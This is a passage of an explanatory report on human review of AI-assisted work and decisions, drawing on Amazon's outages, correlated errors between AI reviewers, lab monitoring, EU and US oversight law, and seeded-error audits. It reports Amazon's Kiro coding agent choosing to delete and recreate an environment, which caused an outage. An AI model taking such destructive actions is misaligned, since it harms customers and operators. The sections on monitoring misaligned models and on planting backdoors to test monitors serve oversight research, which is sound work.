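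A staged release depends on bugs being visible. If a change goes to 100,000 users first and crashes the app for one in 1,000, the about 100 new crashes are likely to stand out. If the change instead shows one user in 1,000 somebody else's private messages, nothing crashes, and a rollback can't undo the disclosure. A staged release is therefore a poor substitute for review when the harm is silent or permanent.

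Some companies have strengthened these automatic checks as their output has grown. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI, and the company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its capacity for rollbacks, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

Meta also uses AI to write tests. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write tests for a specific code change before it is merged. In this "human-on-the-loop" approach, engineers focus on the changes that the tests flag, but a bug that the tests miss gets no extra attention.

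According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Someone who tells an AI what to build has steered it, even if they never check the result, so the 88% doesn't show how much of the finished code people read.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the need for people can vary widely within one company. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. A single company-wide rule, such as requiring human approval for every task, would waste time on monitoring and might be too weak for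 serving code.

Anthropic introduced its Code Review tool in March 2026. Several AI agents look for bugs in a proposed change, and a person still decides whether to approve it. The change therefore still needs a second person's consent, but a reviewer who sees that the agents found nothing may be tempted to approve it without reading it.

### Amazon's dispute over senior sign-off

Amazon has given the most detailed public account of adding human review back, and has also denied part of what the press reported.

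In December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed a user error in setting access controls, which it said could have happened with any developer tool, according to GeekWire. Amazon also said no customers had inquired about the disruption. It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

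In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and many customers couldn't check out or see prices. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about recent outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change.

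Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied adding a requirement for senior sign-off.

Other documents complicate that denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a document for the meeting named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that the reference was deleted before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the store. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a 90-day safety reset covering about 335 systems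 that directly affect customers.

These accounts could be consistent if the extra friction applied to every change to those 335 systems, with no special rule for changes written by AI. Or the note may have described a rule that Amazon never put into effect. The deletion doesn't settle the matter, since a manager might remove a claim because it is embarrassing or because it is wrong.

Reviewing only AI-written code would not have prevented the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let one person's error spread too far. The systems should have contained the error, but the engineer still relied too much on the AI.

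ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a similar incident at Meta. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyze it. An engineer followed the agent's flawed advice, and employees without authorization could then see sensitive user data.

Senior sign-off would also take a lot of time. If eight junior engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes, their senior colleague needs to spend ten hours a day on reviews alone. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon, points out that mandatory peer review requires the people the company has been laying off. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more incidents to handle each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused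 more outages.

### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Three months after the March outages, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that companies rely too much on human approval. He said that people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compared them to nurses who hear so many false alarms that they stop responding.

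Brandwine offered no measurements, but his view fits the laboratory evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare. He thinks human approval doesn't work at high speed, so companies should save it for the cases that need it.

That is compatible with Amazon's peer review rule, because a colleague can properly consider an engineer's request for access to live systems. A supervisor who is asked to approve each of an agent's 200 steps in an afternoon will soon approve them without reading.

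Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end" in place of repeated approval. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Whoever deployed an agent is responsible for any outage it causes. Amazon also sets fixed bans on destructive actions and narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine says agents behave much better when people explain why an action is forbidden, for example because it would disrupt a live system.

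The limits on agents are the stronger part of this proposal because they can prevent damage even when nobody is watching. Naming a responsible person mostly helps after something has gone wrong. It may make that person more careful about which agents to deploy, but if they have no realistic way to check what an agent does, they could be blamed for failures they couldn't control, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

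Amazon also has a financial interest in the argument. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon sells the cloud services on which companies run AI agents, and that customers will run more agents if they don't have to approve every action. Brandwine could still be right, but Amazon's interest is a reason to ask for data.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), an October memo to engineers, calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures of performance, but adds that such measures have so far tracked results fairly well. A count of reviews can't show how many bugs the reviewers found or missed, so Amazon would need better measures of review to find that out.

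### When a second AI misses the same bug

A company can avoid tiring its reviewers by having one AI model check another's work. This helps less if both models miss the same errors.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of serious bugs. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*

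| Correlation between misses | Bugs that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches 90% of all bugs, so it looks excellent when a company tests it alone. But it catches fewer than half of the bugs the first reviewer missed, which are the only ones the company needed it to catch.

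Different models' errors are probably correlated, because some bugs are hard to see and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Models may also misunderstand instructions in the same way. For example, an insurer's contract might allow 30 business days for an appeal, while the instructions to the AI say only "30 days". A model that assumes calendar days will write the wrong code. If the same model also writes the tests and reviews the code, it will make the same assumption and miss the error.

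People working alone can also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

Elliot Kim and colleagues measured shared errors across more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying a second AI reviewer from a different company only partly solves the problem of shared errors.

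*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. It also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. An AI code reviewer might therefore be too lenient toward code from a similar model.

These studies used models that are now more than a year old, and they mostly tested answers to questions, not code review. The 60% counts only cases in which both models were wrong, so it is a different quantity from *r*. The results are good evidence that *r* is above zero, but a company would have to measure it on its own code to find out whether it is 0.1 or 0.6 for two particular code reviewers.

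Adding a different kind of check may be better than adding another similar model. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon system that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a program can do. Amazon says the system finds very rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. A logical check doesn't interpret text as a language model does, but it can only compare the code with a stated requirement. If an AI has mistakenly written "calendar days" into that requirement, the check will approve code that makes the same mistake.

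### Monitoring inside the AI labs

AI labs have another reason to check their models' work, because a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. So the labs monitor AI agents during a task and also review the output. Monitoring software, often an AI model, can check an agent's actions or its written reasoning and refer suspicious cases to a person.

Researchers are also trying to monitor the calculations inside a model. *Interpretability team priorities update*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (December 2026), reports that the company's researchers have found it difficult to explain completely how a model works but are making progress on tools that translate its internal activity into text. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but Lindsey's team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

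An unreliable monitor can still be worth having if it misses different problems from the other checks. Suppose a first monitor misses 10% of serious problems. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% undetected, while adding one that misses 40% independently of the first leaves 4%. A tool that reads internal activity might be closer to the independent monitor because it examines different evidence, but that would need testing. The calculation also ignores false alarms, which could overwhelm the people who investigate them.

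Outsiders can rarely tell how well a lab's monitoring works. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's monitoring in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

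METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that the public report left out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This difference is a strong argument for giving outside reviewers access to confidential material.

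METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, so it is closer to an auditor than to a second engineer who must approve a change. Its October review also described Anthropic's situation in July. AI companies release new models every few months, so some of the findings may have been out of date by the time METR published them.

METR's reasons matter more than its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that protection weakens as models become more capable, and monitoring has to improve fast enough to replace it. Capabilities are improving quickly. At OpenAI, the share of those two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided doubled between March and October.

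## Laws that require a human in the decision

Most of the checks at software companies and AI labs are voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become inconvenient. For some decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or pay for an operation, the law requires a person to be involved. Such a law can require that the person be present, be competent, have the authority to change the result, and have the time and information to judge it. If it requires only that a person be present, a company can comply by having someone sign the decision.

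### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company or agency can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

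A company that relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It can therefore use software to reject applicants and provide a human only to those who object. Few loan applicants will object if they behave like US insurance patients.

A company might also try to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on every case. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection regulators said that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put this test into statute by treating a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

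The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a related loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

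The Court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, and the person doesn't have to object first. If the Court had accepted the argument, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

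The ruling depends heavily on how often lenders refused applicants with low scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that it was far from obvious that a score counts as a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court gave no percentage, so a lender whose staff approve one in five low-scoring applicants can't be sure whether the ruling applies.

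How often staff agree with the AI is also an imperfect test of their review, because frequent overrides don't prove that they are checking well. A lender worried about the ruling could even encourage a few overrides just to have them on record.

Article 22 may change, but it hasn't yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of permitted uses and making clear that a company could automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention might become a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too, as White reports in *EU member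 states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

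Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled the physicians even though they had trained in evaluating AI output. A developer might comply by adding a warning and a training slide without helping overseers catch more errors.

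The Act is stricter about one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

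A developer that follows those standards is presumed to have complied with the law. Without them, it is unclear how much "effective" oversight has to achieve. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and producing better results together than either the person or the AI could alone. Few human-AI teams in experiments have reached the third level, so a standard that required it would rule out many current arrangements.

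Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the June changes mostly cosmetic and says they only gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. But the delay also leaves people affected by these systems without Article 14's protection for another 16 months or more.

### California's insurance law and the US federal memo

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and stricter. An insurer's AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The AI can still approve care by itself. State regulators may inspect the tool, and the insurer must periodically review how it performs.

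The law covers health plans that California regulates. It generally doesn't cover Medicare Advantage plans, the subject of the nH Predict lawsuit, or employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law governs both.

The main document covering the US government's own AI systems is M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place or stop using such systems. The safeguards include testing before use, training for operators, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, human review for people who appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memo doesn't itself give a person who lost benefits a right to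 sue.

| Rule | Person present | Competence | Authority | Time and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Needed to avoid the ban; on request in contract and consent cases | Required by the guidelines | Required by the guidelines | All relevant data; no minimum time |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | During use, but usually not for every case | Required, with training | Can disregard, reverse or stop | Ability to understand the system, and "support"; no minimum time |
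| SB 1120 | For every medical-necessity denial | License and relevant clinical competence | Makes the decision | Recommendation, history and circumstances; no minimum time |
| M-25-21 | Oversight suited to the use; review on appeal where appropriate | Training required | Ability to intervene | Ongoing monitoring; no minimum time |

### A reviewer with 500 cases a day

Suppose an insurer gives a physician 500 recommended denials to review in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 58 seconds for each, with no breaks. The physician is licensed and trained, has read a warning about automation bias, and can reverse any denial with one click. On paper, the insurer has met the first three requirements.

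If a proper review takes six minutes, the physician can review 80 cases a day and has to sign the other 420 unread. Suppose 5% of the 500 recommended denials are wrong and the physician catches 60% of the errors in reviewed cases. About four of the 25 wrong denials will be among the 80 reviewed, and the physician will catch two or three of them, so 22 or 23 patients will receive a wrong denial signed by a physician.

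The insurer might well be breaking the law. SB 1120 requires the physician to consider the patient's history, which is hardly possible in 58 seconds, and European regulators would probably call so short a review a token gesture. But someone would have to discover any violation, and the patient sees only a signed letter, while the insurer owns the records of how long the physician spent. Complying would take 50 hours of work a day, or six to seven physicians instead of one, so the insurer saves a lot of money as long as nobody checks.

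Real reviewers may have spent much less than 58 seconds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using software that matched diagnoses to approved procedures. Cigna disputed the report and said that the process was simple sorting, not AI, and applied to care that patients had already received. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the practice go ahead, but did not find that Cigna broke the law.

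### Courts that looked behind the signature

Courts have sometimes asked what the human reviewer actually did. In the clearest example, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its risk staff made these decisions, and in 2021 a Dutch court accepted its account that two employees had to agree on each one. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. It found that, even with two reviewers, Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

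In 2020, Austria's data protection authority banned an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A court lifted the ban that year because caseworkers had the final say, but Austria's highest administrative court overturned that decision two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The caseworkers' formal authority was no longer enough to justify lifting the ban, and the lower court had to examine how far the score determined what they did.

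Mandatory review can also change many outcomes. In a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, the CJEU noted that human reviewers had rejected as false matches at least five out of six people flagged by the automated system in 2018 and 2019. The Court required an individual human review of every match and clear criteria for the reviewers. This review was easier than most because the system's flags were usually wrong, which gave reviewers good reason to stay suspicious. The figures also don't establish whether reviewers discarded the right flags.

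These cases are few, and each took years. The nH Predict lawsuit also depends on whether doctors really made the decisions, and the court has not yet ruled on that question.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that they do harm, because they make flawed systems look acceptable without making them safe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

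1. Governments want to use algorithms for decisions in which mistakes can do serious damage, and they offer human oversight as the protection.
2. This protects people only if the overseers can recognize bad advice and correct it without spoiling good advice.
3. Research shows that people generally can't do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore don't provide the protection they promise.
5. The promise still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt systems they would otherwise have to justify or abandon. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line staff.

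Studies of judges, recruiters and radiologists give the third premise a lot of support, but it isn't true everywhere, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County showed. Most of Green's argument requires only the safer premise that nobody should assume oversight works in an office until someone has tested it there.

The fifth premise is harder to establish, because it depends on what governments would have done without the policies. *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, fits it well. A defendant objected that a secret commercial formula had influenced his sentence. The state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence and they received written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion therefore helped make the tool legally acceptable. But governments adopted Robodebt and MiDAS without any human reviewer to make them look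 respectable, so if oversight rules were abolished, governments might still adopt such tools and simply stop pretending to oversee them.

One reply to Green is that a legal duty keeps someone in the decision who can refuse and has something to lose. A physician who signs an insurer's denials without reading them risks their license, which software doesn't have. This matters most when the organization wants the wrong result, since people refuse dishonest instructions more often than the models in Köbis's experiments did. The duty works less well if the physician has no time to read the files and becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the insurer's staffing decisions.

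Oversight laws also help people challenge decisions made about them. The Uber drivers won because Article 22 gave a court grounds to ask what the reviewers had done. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight concentrates on the professional using the system and should also examine whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A right to an explanation and a human hearing helps that person even if the first reviewer was useless. But as with insurance appeals, most people never use such rights.

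The strongest reply is that legislators can require proof that human review works. The FTC's order on Meta already requires both product reviews and independent audits. A law could require an insurer to show how much time its reviewers have and how many known errors they catch. If the insurer couldn't show this, the law would treat its decisions as fully automated. The Amsterdam court did something close to this when it held Uber's lack of evidence against the company.

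Green would probably agree with much of this. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. His critics could accept the demand for evidence and still keep the human reviewer. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when the evidence is missing. Green would not let the agency deploy the system, while most current laws allow it as long as a person is involved in the decision. The people drafting the AI Act's missing standards could still make a measured catch rate part of "effective" oversight before December 2027.

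## Designs that keep a check working

Some review designs are meant to make people think harder about each case. Others measure how well people review, or set a point at which the organization must stop using the AI.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An insurer could have examiners record their own decision on a claim before the AI's recommendation appears. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, anything that interrupts a quick judgment to make a person think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

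In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such prompts in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to choose first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove:

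| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Accuracy across all questions did not detectably improve. The averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the prompts may have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. That estimate is rough, but if it held for an AI that is wrong in only 5% of cases, the prompts would cause more errors than they prevented.

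The experiment detected no difference in how well the three prompts worked, so it doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. Participants also found the systems with prompts more complex.

Other experiments tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, and reduced it more when they saw the advice before giving their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on pretrial risk, in which people were most accurate when they made their own estimate first.

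Offices often show staff the AI's rating before they make their own judgment. Officials in Catalonia who assess prisoners with a risk tool called RisCanvi see its rating first, then confirm or change it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This procedure gives officials little reason to form their own view, though the low override rate doesn't prove that they rely on RisCanvi too much, since it may be right about most other prisoners.

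Later tests of forcing prompts have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people writing answers based on a document used less of the AI's text when they had to write their own answer first, but this did not offset the damage when the AI made things up. A face-matching study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, calls the evidence for deciding first "preliminary".

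Making the AI's answer easier to check may reduce over-reliance more than making it harder to get. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested giving people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they would have to work out the rest. In shortest-route and text-correction tasks, this reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

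It isn't clear how well any of this carries over to professionals. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices. Seven of the 22 reported that their interventions improved people's reliance on AI, five reported that they made it worse, and six reported no explicit effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly finds that most work on oversight either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual.

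Deciding first also loses much of the time AI is supposed to save. If an examiner needs six minutes to judge a claim alone and two to check a recommendation, deciding first adds at least four minutes. An insurer could instead require it on a random tenth of claims, which would add an average of at least 24 seconds per claim. Examiners would keep some practice in judging claims, and the insurer would have their initial answers, which it needs to measure over-reliance.

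### Showing uncertainty and abstaining

An AI system can also display how confident it is, or abstain from giving a recommendation in doubtful cases. Either could direct reviewers' effort to the cases that need it.

In the meal experiment, showing people the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no detectable difference to how well they did, compared with showing them only the explanation.

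Abstention did change how people treated advice in the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, in which 455 people made eight decisions. For some of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice:

| Participants | Accepted advice when the AI always advised | Accepted advice when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
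| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts also found the work about 20% less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But the AI's advice was always sound and it abstained at random, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people avoid errors. Bad advice might do more harm if users had become more willing to accept it.

In real use, abstention works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims and abstains on the 100 claims it is least sure about, leaving examiners to judge them. Those 100 include 30 of the errors. The other 900 contain the 20 errors the AI was more confident about, and examiners may find these harder to notice because they are rare.

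Abstention also creates work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's tasks and 29.6% of the other's. An organization that compared only their accuracy would have missed a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

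### Planting known errors

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners with seeded errors. The method, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it, and the software records the result. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger examined a system at a European airport that projects fake threats onto X-ray images. Screeners caught 88% of these threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the mix of images, they found that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the threats projected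 onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. If screeners recognize the fakes, the 88% figure may overstate how many real threats they would catch.

Seeded errors can reveal when attention declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a security research newsletter, describes a study of projection data from airport checkpoints. Under a high workload, screeners' hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. An insurer could use data like this to schedule breaks.

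Judging one examiner reliably takes many seeded errors. An examiner who catches 16 of 20 has an observed catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If the examiner catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends combining data over time and using a large, representative library of threats.

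Planting errors may also help people catch real ones, because it makes errors seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, but they did not inspect more shapes.

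Seeding one kind of error may not help people find other kinds. In another of the experiments, when the researchers planted only one of two targets, students got no better at finding the other. An insurer that planted only duplicate bills might make its examiners better at spotting duplicate bills but not other errors.

The students also saw one planted target for every three real trials. At that rate, an insurer's examiners would have to read a third more claims. In two of the experiments, students took longer to conclude that nothing was there, about 8% longer in the first.

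*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planted targets with double reading in simulated breast screening, with a less encouraging result. Volunteers without medical training searched images for letters or for blurred ovals resembling tumors. Either two people read each image, or one person did and the time saved went into reading extra images with planted targets. These extra images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%.

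With the more realistic ovals, planting raised both hits and false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In the experiment with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, up from 13.5. The researchers concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Planting errors may therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate, which doesn't always reduce total errors.

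AI labs have started planting errors to test their monitoring software, but apparently not to test their human reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe Apollo's tests of automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. They write that no company has run a comparable test of its human reviewers or shared one publicly. They recommend planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the software and the reviewers.

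Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, after software has filtered and summarized the rest. Few planted flaws would reach a person, so a test of the whole process would mostly measure the software. To learn how well the reviewers do, a lab would also have to plant flaws directly among the 50.

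People who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, so the results will probably overstate how well they normally catch errors. Whoever plants the errors should therefore be independent of both the reviewers and the team that wants to launch. They also have to remove each error before it takes effect, since a planted denial that reached a patient would do harm.

### Auditing a random sample

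Organizations can plant known errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, and audit a sample after review to estimate how many real errors remain. Ideally, the auditors don't see what the AI or the first reviewer concluded.

Suppose auditors check *n* random cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is *q* and auditors catch a share *d* of errors, the chance of this result is

(1 − *dq*)^*n*

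To support the claim that the error rate is below *q* with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. The table gives the number of cases needed:

| Claim about the error rate | If auditors catch every error | If auditors catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 498 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 |

At six minutes a case, auditing 498 cases takes about 50 hours and auditing 49,928 takes about 5,000. These sample sizes are large enough only if the auditors find no errors. An audit that allows for one error needs 473 cases to support the 1% claim, even if the auditors catch everything. The organization also has to estimate the auditors' catch rate, and one way is to plant known errors among the audited cases.

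Random sampling finds common errors more reliably than rare ones, even when the rare ones are severe. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 decisions, and 20 of them wrongly deny urgent cancer treatment. If auditors check 500 random decisions and catch 60% of the errors in them, they have about a 6% chance of finding any of the 20 wrongful denials.

Now suppose the insurer knows that 2,000 of the decisions were denials of cancer treatment, and the auditors check 500 of those instead. Their chance of finding at least one wrongful denial rises to 96% with the same amount of work.

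The insurer would still need the random sample to estimate its overall error rate and find problems in claims that nobody thought risky. It can't simply pool the two samples, because cancer denials would then count for far more than their share of decisions.

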